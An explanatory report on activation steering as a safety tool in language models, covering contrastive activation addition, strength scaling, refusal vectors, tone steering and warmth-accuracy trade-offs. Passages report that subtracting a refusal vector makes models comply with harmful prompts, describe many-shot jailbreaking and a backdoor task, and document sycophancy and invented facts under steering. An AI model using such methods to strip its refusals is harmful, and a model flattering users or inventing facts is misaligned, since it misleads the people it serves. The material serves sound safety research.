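# Activation steering as a safety tool in deployed language models: what it can change and what it cannot

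## What activation steering does and what a live service needs from it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the model's weights, the billions of fixed values produced by training, unchanged. An operator who wants an assistant to sound warmer, or to refuse dangerous requests more often, adds one list of numbers at one point in the computation, and the answers change. Researchers also call this activation engineering or representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews more than 130 papers. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, who wrote it, prefer "representation engineering" because the term also covers methods that edit the weights. Most published measurements come from open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they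 are weaker evidence about the much larger models that companies sell.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, one step (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens and another (a feed-forward network) transforms the result. The layer then adds its output to the token's running list, called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

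Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, while Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Steering relies on the assumption that many properties a person would recognise, such as positive sentiment or refusal, correspond to directions in that space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and it is only approximately true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) suggests that steering becomes unreliable where a single direction describes the behaviour poorly.

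### Adding a direction and removing one

Write h for an activation at the chosen layer and v for the steering vector, a fixed direction in activation space. The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it. The other basic operation deletes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

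Here h·v is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum the results) and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The fraction is the number of copies of v in the activation, and the formula subtracts that many. *Representation Engineering* (2023) lists both operations, along with a variant that pushes each activation further along v if h·v is positive and further in the opposite direction if h·v is negative.

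The vector itself usually comes from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. CAA subtracts average activations on examples without a behaviour from average activations on examples with it:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Each of the N examples is a multiple-choice question that appears twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the opposite answer. One corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The researchers record the activation at the answer letter. Because the two versions differ only in that letter, subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of the question's content, and averaging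 over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise. To steer, they add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the effect was largest around layer 13, and making one vector took under five minutes on a single GPU.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, and that activations average (2,1) on examples with the behaviour and (0,1) on examples without it. Then v is the difference, (2,0). Steering the activation (1,3) at strength 0.5 adds (1,0) and gives (2,3). To remove the direction instead, we divide the dot product of (1,3) and v, which is 2, by the squared length of v, which is 4. The result is 0.5, so we subtract half of v from (1,3) and get (0,3). Both operations leave the second number, which is unrelated to the behaviour, at 3.

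A different activation, (5,3), already shows a lot of the behaviour. Addition moves it to (6,3), while removal moves it to (0,3), the same place as before. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of CAA: the method adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present, so one strength can leave two answers with very different amounts of it. Removal can also go wrong, because zero along the direction does not necessarily mean that the behaviour is absent. If the two averages were (6,1) and (4,1), v would still be (2,0), but removal would put the activation well outside both groups.

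Activation steering has several variants. A trained steering vector is optimised against a loss or reward instead of being computed by averaging examples. Feature steering raises or lowers one feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many parts that are easier to interpret. Conditional steering adds the vector only when the activations meet a test. The test can be a probe, a small classifier that reads activations without changing them. Activation capping changes activations only when their component along a chosen direction leaves a set range.

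### Relative strength

A steering strength of 0.5 means little by itself, because its effect depends on how long v is and how long the activations are. Relative strength puts the two on one scale. It is the length of the added vector divided by the usual length of the residual stream at that layer:

relative strength = |α| ‖v‖ / r

with r the average of ‖h‖ over ordinary text. In the toy example the added vector has length 1. If (1,3), with a length of about 3.16, is a typical activation, the relative strength is about 0.32.

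Models differ greatly in r. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model, each at the layer under study. A vector of length 10 therefore has a relative strength of less than 0.01 in the Qwen model and nearly 0.3 in the Llama model. Raw strengths can't be meaningfully compared between models, yet *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that papers tend to report strengths in raw units.

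*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) provides a reference point for judging steering strength. In a vision-language model, the average difference between activations on threatening and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59, in layers where the residual stream's length was about 244 to 391. That difference corresponds to a relative strength of roughly 0.15. A relative strength of 1 would be about seven times any contrast in the data, and *FearCaut-Qwen* warns that text would degenerate at that level.

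The choice of r also needs to be stated. Raj averages activation length over calibration text, whereas *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) divides by the length of each activation as it is produced. The two methods can give different relative strengths within a single response. In the Qwen model above, the average activation length was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the model's response, so the relative strength of a fixed push of length 1,000 rises from 0.63 to 1.19 once the response begins.

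### Neighbouring methods and a short history

Prompting changes the text that the model receives. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training. Retrieval looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, which can supply facts the model never learned. An output filter inspects the finished text and blocks or replaces it. Steering changes the model's activations as it generates text, without changing the prompt or weights or editing the finished text. An operator can switch it on or off, or change its strength, for each request, but needs access to the activations at a chosen layer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) notes that the interfaces through which companies rent out their models generally do not allow this.

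That paper gave the method its present form, but related methods came earlier. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations as it wrote, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by optimisation. Turner and colleagues instead ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference to the model's activations on new text. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, over 90% of completions from GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

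A single pair of prompts makes a noisy vector, and Panickssery and colleagues developed CAA after observing that the technique did not work consistently across behaviours. They also moved from small text-completion models to Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat, which had already been trained with human feedback to be safe, and tested seven behaviours that bear on safety, including refusal and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user). Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al. (2024), after the conference version. The paper reports that steering worked for every behaviour tested, but in its own results for the 13B model, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60. Large steering strengths also damaged the free text, so the researchers kept to a narrow range.

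### What a demonstration can leave out

Turner and colleagues state that each of their showcase examples is the most compelling of the first three completions. Choosing examples this way is reasonable for showing that an effect exists. But a live service sends every completion to a user, so it has to meet conditions that a demonstration does not.

The effect of steering must hold on untested inputs and in free text. Braun notes that a vector that works on average does nothing or has the opposite effect on some inputs. Raj tested new questions and new formats separately on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the average gain was 0.125 on the data used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new questions. In free text, reversing the direction of the same hallucination vectors did not reverse their effect. An AI judge scored invented content at 1.86 out of 4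 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. There were only 24 prompts per behaviour, but a team that tested only multiple-choice answers would have missed the problem.

Steering must also preserve the model's other abilities. Capability loss is the fall in accuracy that steering causes on unrelated tasks, and it can occur on tasks that weren't checked when the steering strength was chosen. Raj selected strengths that kept the estimated loss on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points, then tested the same settings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy there fell by an average of 10.24 points. The test used only 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually, so the result suggests that such losses can occur but doesn't reliably measure their size. A safety vector can also cause over-refusal, where the model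 refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

Some users will be hostile. Panickssery and colleagues note that people often find "jailbreaks", inputs that make a model produce harmful content despite its safety training. A user of a hosted service cannot change the steering vector, but the user's prompt affects the activations to which the service adds it. Results on polite test questions don't show whether steering still works when someone searches for a way around it.

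Finally, the change must be testable and reversible. Large services already treat ordinary software this way. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) reports that every code and configuration change at Meta goes through an automatic health check on its way into production, and that most release systems return to the previous version if the check fails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar routine for AI systems: releasing to a small share of traffic first, setting acceptance criteria and triggers for withdrawal, and afterwards watching for signs such as unusual refusals. Steering is easy to reverse because it leaves the weights unchanged, so setting α to zero restores the original model. Testing is harder because some failures, such as a model becoming too agreeable, don't produce an error message.

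Wehner and colleagues list a low impact on capabilities among the advantages of steering and say production use is possible, but they conclude that practical use still requires better reliability, longer outputs, robustness to unfamiliar inputs and preservation of general abilities. Raj's later measurements fit this more cautious conclusion.

### The claim

A vector that met all these conditions might still be useful for some purposes and useless for others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with plain prompting. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They infer that steering can strengthen tendencies already present in the model but struggles to add knowledge.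 The scores alone are not enough to show this. GPT-4.1 rated how well each answer showed the target trait, and steering also cut coherence across the trials from about 88 to 49.3, so a poor imitation of Marie Curie could result from missing facts or from incoherence. Turner and colleagues had earlier doubted that the method could teach a model a new skill, and said they had not examined its effect on reasoning.

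The claim examined here is that steering changes a model's dispositions (general tendencies such as warmth, caution or flattery) but not its knowledge or reasoning. In the narrow sense, this means a vector cannot supply a fact or skill that the model did not learn in training. People often take it to mean that steering cannot make a model more accurate at all. This broader claim is much easier to refute, because a model may have learned a correct answer that it does not normally give.

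## How an added vector changes what the model writes

Steering adds the same vector, αv, whatever the user asks. If v makes answers warmer, that change suits both a request for a recipe and a question about a tax form. But a model that gets the capitals of France and Peru wrong needs a different correction for each, toward "Paris" in one case and "Lima" in the other. This is the main reason to expect steering to change dispositions more easily than knowledge. The argument is exact in one simple case and less exact when the vector is added at an earlier layer.

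### A vector at the last layer

Suppose an operator adds the vector after the last layer, and ignore normalisation, the step that rescales an activation before the model uses it. The model multiplies the activation by a fixed table that has one row, w, for each token in its vocabulary. The result for each token is a score called a logit. With steering, the logit of token t is

wₜ·(h + αv) = wₜ·h + α(wₜ·v)

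Only the first term depends on the question, so the amount steering adds to a given token's logit is the same for every question.

To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose only two openings are possible, "Sorry" for a refusal and "Sure" for compliance. The odds of refusal are the probability of "Sorry" divided by the probability of "Sure". Adding 2 to the logit of "Sorry" multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, with these results:

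| Chance of refusal before | Chance of refusal after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |

An added vector changes the output most when the model is nearly undecided, and it has almost no effect on a request that the model was nearly certain to answer. A small change to the opening of an answer can greatly change the rest, because the model continues from it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a last-layer vector to improve reasoning. The vector worked mainly by making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely, and just putting those words at the start of the answer recovered about three quarters of the gain.

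A larger addition, of about 6.9, brings the 0.1% request to even odds of refusal, but it does the same to every harmless request that began at 0.1%. Requests that start with equal chances of refusal still have equal chances afterward, and the order of the rest doesn't change. A last-layer vector can therefore make this model refuse more, but it can't make the model better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

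The same algebra limits which factual errors an added vector can correct. Suppose a model names Lima as the capital of France and Paris as the capital of Peru. Correcting the first answer requires a vector that raises "Paris" relative to "Lima", and correcting the second requires the opposite, so no single vector corrects both.

Adding a fixed vector can still raise accuracy when the model's errors are all in the same direction. For example, a model that judges whether statements are true might give "true" a probability of 40% for every true statement and 5% for every false one. If it always picks the more likely answer, it calls every statement false. A vector that adds 2 to the logit of "true" raises those probabilities to 83% and 28%, which makes every judgement correct. The vector can do this without supplying any facts because the model already gave true statements a higher probability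 than false ones, and the shift moves only the true ones above 50%.

Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, which compete for probability. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed the last-layer formula with a full vocabulary in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They proved that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls, because the few tokens that the vector favours most eventually take probability from the rest. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so there can be a range of strengths where the model expresses the concept before its output narrows to a few words. The peak's position depends on the prompt, so no single strength will be best for every user. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words and that a prompt contains only one concept. Ordinary language doesn't meet these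 assumptions, but they found the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models.

### What a refusal vector acts on

Operators usually add vectors in the middle layers, where the residual stream carries them into later attention and feed-forward steps. Attention has two parts. One part, which researchers call the QK circuit, computes attention scores that set how much each earlier token contributes. The other, the OV circuit, determines what each of those tokens contributes. The scores for a given position sum to 1, so if every token carries the same added vector, the weighted average contains exactly that vector:

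Σ sⱼ(hⱼ + αv) = Σ sⱼhⱼ + αv

where sⱼ is the score of token j. Unless the vector changes the scores themselves, it passes through attention as a fixed addition, whichever tokens the scores favour.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested whether this happens for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They made each vector as in CAA, by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. To measure how much steering depends on attention scores, they saved each model's scores from a run without steering and made the steered model use them. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they froze the OV circuit in the same way. With the vector subtracted, Gemma 2 2B complied with 80% of harmful prompts. This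 fell to 74% with the attention scores frozen and to 6% with the OV circuit frozen.

The refusal vector thus has little effect on which tokens the model draws on. Cheng and colleagues also derived the vector's direct contribution to each attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer). This contribution has the same direction for every input, although normalisation changes its size. When they translated these contributions into vocabulary, one head in Gemma 2 2B gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". The contributions look very much like the fixed push in the last-layer example, spread over several layers.

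About 10% of the connections between the models' components were also enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of a vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. When they kept 9 of the 3,072 numbers for Llama 3.2 3B, the rate at which the model complied with an unfamiliar set of harmful prompts dropped by only about 5%.

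This evidence covers one behaviour, at one layer in each model. Cheng and colleagues also did not closely examine the feed-forward steps. When they removed the vector's direct input to those steps, steering lost 45.17% of its effect. A large share of the effect therefore passes through the feed-forward steps, and because these are non-linear, adding the same vector need not always produce the same result.

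### Steering compared with examples in the prompt

A user can also shift a model's behaviour by filling the prompt with examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both methods with one equation. They treat the model as if it held a probability, which they call a belief, that a concept such as a narcissistic persona applies to the conversation. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior, the probability before any evidence arrives. In this report's notation, their equation is

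log-odds of the concept = b + aα + γNᵏ

where b is the starting value, a converts steering strength into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), N is the number of examples, and γ and k describe how the evidence builds up. The exponent k is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

The equation predicts that the probability of the behaviour will follow an S-shaped curve as the number of examples, N, increases (with N rescaled as Nᵏ), and another as steering strength increases. It also predicts that the two effects will add in log-odds, so anyone who has fitted the equation can calculate how many examples will tip a steered model into the behaviour.

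Suppose, for illustration, that b is −4, γ is 1 and k is 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when the square root of N is 4, which takes 16 examples. Adding 2 to the log-odds by steering towards the behaviour cuts this to 4 examples, and subtracting 2 by steering away from it raises the number to 36. This matters for a live service because an attack called many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. If the equation holds, a safety vector of fixed strength makes the attacker supply more examples but does not rule the attack out.

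Bigelow and colleagues tested the predictions mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using CAA vectors and up to 128 examples. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, across five personas that included psychopathy and moral nihilism. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the model's behaviour switched.

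The researchers fitted the equation to averages over many prompts, so the close fit does not show that the vector affects every question equally. A vector that strongly affected half the prompts and barely affected the rest could also produce a smooth average. The pattern also did not hold at large steering strengths, and steering usually worked in only one layer or a few. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a model may not represent a concept at all, in which case no amount of steering will change its belief in it. This fits the narrow claim about knowledge, but they did not test it.

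### When a fixed vector has a variable effect

Feed-forward layers contain units that respond only above a threshold. For example, a unit might output zero until its input passes 3 and then output the excess. A vector that adds 1 to the input has no effect on the output if the input was 1, but raises the output from 2 to 3 if the input was 5. Dozens of these layers can follow the point where the vector is added, and the differences can build up.

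Normalisation also makes the effect of steering vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* distinguishes steering's effect on an activation's direction from its effect on the activation's length. Adding the same vector turns a short activation further than a long one, so the vector's influence varies between tokens even before it reaches a feed-forward step.

A fixed vector can even produce behaviour that depends on a condition in the input. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that had generalised surprisingly far from their training examples. In many cases, the fine-tuning had in effect added one constant vector. They then trained vectors directly and got the same generalisation, including on a backdoor task, where the model should behave differently when a particular trigger is present. They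 added the same vector to every input, with or without the trigger, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model combined the vector with the rest of the input.

Hewitt (2026) poses a more direct challenge in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In the two-opening example, a larger α can only push the odds further in the same direction, whereas here it changes which behaviour appears. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors for two tasks and found that their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task. An operator who adds a warmth vector to a caution vector therefore can't assume that the result will be warm and cautious.

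One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors by optimisation, so they may be artificial in a way that an average of real activations is not. He replies that averages in such large spaces are odd objects too, that trained vectors generally steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it formally. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. His experiments show that such vectors exist in ordinary language models, but not how often a vector made by CAA behaves this way. They are still a good reason to repeat the full evaluation whenever the strength changes, instead of assuming that doubling the strength doubles the effect.

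### Different vectors with the same effect

If many vectors produce the same behaviour, we can infer less about the model from a successful vector than its label suggests. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that behaviour alone cannot identify one vector as correct. When α is small, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is a table of how sensitive each logit is to each number in the activation. If a nonzero vector u has no effect on the logits (Ju = 0), adding any multiple of u to v produces a vector that steers in the same way, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

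Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the original steering vector hardly changed the outputs. The average difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, and researchers commonly treat differences below 0.2 as negligible. But each random vector had a length of only 1, while activations can be dozens of times longer, so a vector that short might have had little effect in any direction. In a separate test, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noise in the classifiers that scored the text, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

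The refusal experiments give firmer support. Cheng and colleagues made vectors in three ways, one by averaging and two by training. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction), yet they worked through largely interchangeable sets of connections. After the researchers removed the less important numbers from each vector, the remaining positions also overlapped more than chance would predict. The vectors seem to share a small part that produces the steering effect and to differ in much of the rest.

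A vector labelled "honesty" may therefore make answers more honest without being the model's own representation of honesty. Similarly, if one CAA vector doesn't improve factual answers, another vector still might. Braun found that steering works better when the activation differences between paired examples point in similar directions, which a team can measure before steering. This check helps identify unpromising vectors, but it cannot show what the best possible vector would do. Researchers have already trained vectors that encode a fact and others that raise mathematics scores. The expectation that steering changes a model's dispositions but not its knowledge therefore needs to be tested for each vector, at the layer and strength that the service will use.

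## Tone, style and personality

Tone should be among the easiest things to steer, and the high scores Bas and Novak report for personality traits are consistent with this. Results for sentiment, readability and writing style are mostly consistent with it too, but steering worked only at moderate strengths and only for some styles. Tone is also hard to separate from content. When researchers steered news summaries towards positive sentiment, the models sometimes reported good news that was not in the article.

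### How researchers score tone

Most scores for tone come from software. For sentiment, a program can look up each word in a list of positive and negative words, or a classifier can rate the whole passage. For traits such as formality or sarcasm, researchers usually ask a second language model to rate each answer, often from 0 to 100.

Warmth needs a definition first. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define it as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. To measure it, Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely a text is in a friend's mouth and in a stranger's:

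warmth = log P(text after "The friend said") − log P(text after "The stranger said")

If GPT-2 assigns a text twice as high a probability after the first phrase as after the second, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Human raters also judged models with higher scores to be warmer. But friends tend to agree with each other, so a high score may partly reflect agreement, and a team that maximises it could end up selecting for flattery.

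Human ratings of steered text are rarer. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected more than 7,000 from 190 people. They made vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments and added them at every layer of an uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B, at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Strengths of about 0.15 reliably increased the target emotion and kept the text understandable. Setting aside variation due to other factors, steering explained about 62% of the variation in ratings for disgust but only 4% for surprise. Human and automatic ratings of text quality had an average correlation of 0.78, but individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so how well an automatic score can substitute for human judgement depends on the setting.

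### Steering the tone of summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on a common practical task, writing summaries. They had 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They made CAA vectors for sentiment, readability, toxicity and topic, mostly from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, and added them at strengths from −5 to 5.

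Steering changed sentiment, readability and topic in every dataset and at every model size. The researchers also compared it with adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a request to emphasise positive outcomes. These are the average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for the property | Steering at strength 1 | Steering at strength 2 |
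|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Focus on a chosen topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the vector did about as well as the instruction. At strength 2, it had a much larger effect on sentiment and topic, but the summaries were close to breaking down. Above 2, quality fell substantially in all the models, by measures that included repetition and similarity to human-written summaries. In Llama 3 8B, similarity to the human summaries stayed stable under sentiment steering at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell outside that range. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

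As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as positive events for a positive summary, and then began repeating words associated with the vector. Sentiment vectors caused more invention than readability vectors, perhaps because a sad article contains few facts that suit a cheerful summary, whereas simpler wording requires no new facts. The invented facts are more dangerous for an operator than the repetition, because the summary still reads well.

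The models had safety training against toxicity, however, and steering alone produced toxic text only at strengths of about 2 or more, where the output often degenerated into repeated insults. When the prompt also asked for toxic language, Llama 3 3B produced it at moderate strengths.

The paper's abstract calls prompting the weaker form of control, but its detailed results show this only in small models. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, and prompting had almost no effect on quality. A team with a large model therefore has less reason to use steering just to change tone.

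Combining steering with prompting worked best. With a matching instruction in the prompt, Braun and colleagues moved the average sentiment of Gemma 3 12B to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At a given strength, the combination damaged quality more than steering alone did. It still helped because the instruction let the researchers use a much weaker vector. All of these scores are automatic, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss subtle invented facts.

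### Making a vector from a description

CAA needs a set of contrasting examples for each behaviour, and writing them takes work. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, an automated method that needs only a description of the trait. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) described the steps of this method and used it for 36 writing preferences.

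The researchers give a capable language model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet) a one-line definition of a trait, such as a formal and professional tone. It writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and ordinary questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model they want to steer then answers the questions under both sets of instructions, because the vector has to come from its own activations. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers keep positive examples that score above 50 and negative examples that score below it. As in CAA, they subtract the average activations for the negative examples from those for the positive examples, but they average over all the tokens in each answer.

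*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that subtracting a persona vector at run time could counteract unwanted traits introduced by fine-tuning. Developers can also use persona vectors during training or to monitor a model. Chen and colleagues found good agreement between their judge and human ratings for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but this agreement is weaker support for the judge's ratings of rhyme or sarcasm.

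Subbiah and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their vectors. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at or above 75 out of 100. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences were among the ten least effective in both. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and words that imitate sounds worked well only in Llama.

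Most of the traits that steering produces successfully affect the whole answer or resemble the way these models already write. The vector adds the same push throughout the answer, which can produce a formal tone because formality suits every sentence. A constant push is less suited to rhyme, which matters mainly at the end of a line.

Those were the best-case results, because the researchers tested each vector on the kind of question they had used to make and tune it. They then applied the same vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many trait scores changed substantially, with more losses in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and the use of headings transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since GPT-4.1 mini judged the original answers on a scale of 0 to 100 and GPT-4o judged the emails and summaries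 on a scale of −2 to 2. Even so, a team that tunes a formal-tone vector on general questions can't assume it will work on customer emails.

### Combining several vectors

An operator might want an assistant to be warm, brief and formal at once. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining two steering vectors, including applying them at different layers and removing any overlap between them. With every method, the average trait score was at least 15 points lower than with each vector alone, and one trait often dominated the other.

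The method that best preserved coherence rescales each vector to length 1, averages the vectors and multiplies the result by one strength:

h′ = h + α · (1/n) Σ vₖ/‖vₖ‖

where n is the number of traits. At layer 20 in Qwen, this gave an average trait score of 56.4, about 20 points below the single-vector scores, with coherence of 75.9. Methods that kept each vector's own strength left Qwen's coherence between 37 and 48. In Llama, the rescaled average at layer 20 lowered the trait score by about 23 points and kept coherence at 87.6.

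With four traits, most methods produced no sign of the requested styles in emails and summaries, or scored below zero. The formula partly explains this loss, because each vector receives half of α with two traits but only a quarter with four. If the vectors are at right angles, the length of the combined vector also falls, from about 0.71α to 0.5α. The text became more coherent as traits were added, as we would expect from weaker steering. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising α with the number of traits, but this requires retuning for every new combination.

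Reports on personality are more favourable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work that combines ten persona vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension (such as extraversion). Broad personality traits may combine better than writing styles, but a team would still need to test the exact combination it plans to use.

### Whether a gentler model makes more mistakes

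The best-known evidence that warmth harms accuracy comes from training rather than steering. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses to be warmer without changing their meaning, then fine-tuned five models on the results: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

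Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on standard knowledge and mathematics benchmarks barely fell, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

To check whether fine-tuning itself reduced accuracy, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same responses. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, could also reduce accuracy, though the losses were smaller and less consistent.

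Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause of these declines. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original responses and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original responses often did as much damage. Llama's score on common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set of responses. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

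The two sets of results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their models were smaller than the ones Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold, so fine-tuning itself may have done more harm. Warmth may also have contributed to the harm in their results. When they used training data that matched the tests, warm responses still reduced scores on a test of honesty under pressure in all three models, by 0.09 to 0.23. Responses with a tone suited to each task did less harm in two models and raised the score in the third. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected an increase, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time.

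Steering involves no new training data, so the mismatch that Shi and colleagues describe can't affect it directly. But Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that warm language in human writing often appears alongside reluctance to contradict people. If they are right, a vector made from warm text may include some of that reluctance.

Experiments on a commercial model suggest that steering to reduce flattery can also make a model harsher. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion words from stories written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that these vectors affect both the model's choices and its sycophancy. Adding the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity, at a relative strength of 0.5, made the model more likely to choose that activity, while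 the "hostile" vector made it less likely. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong post, the study also linked the loving, happy and calm vectors to sycophancy, and found that suppressing positive emotions reduced flattery but made the model harsher.

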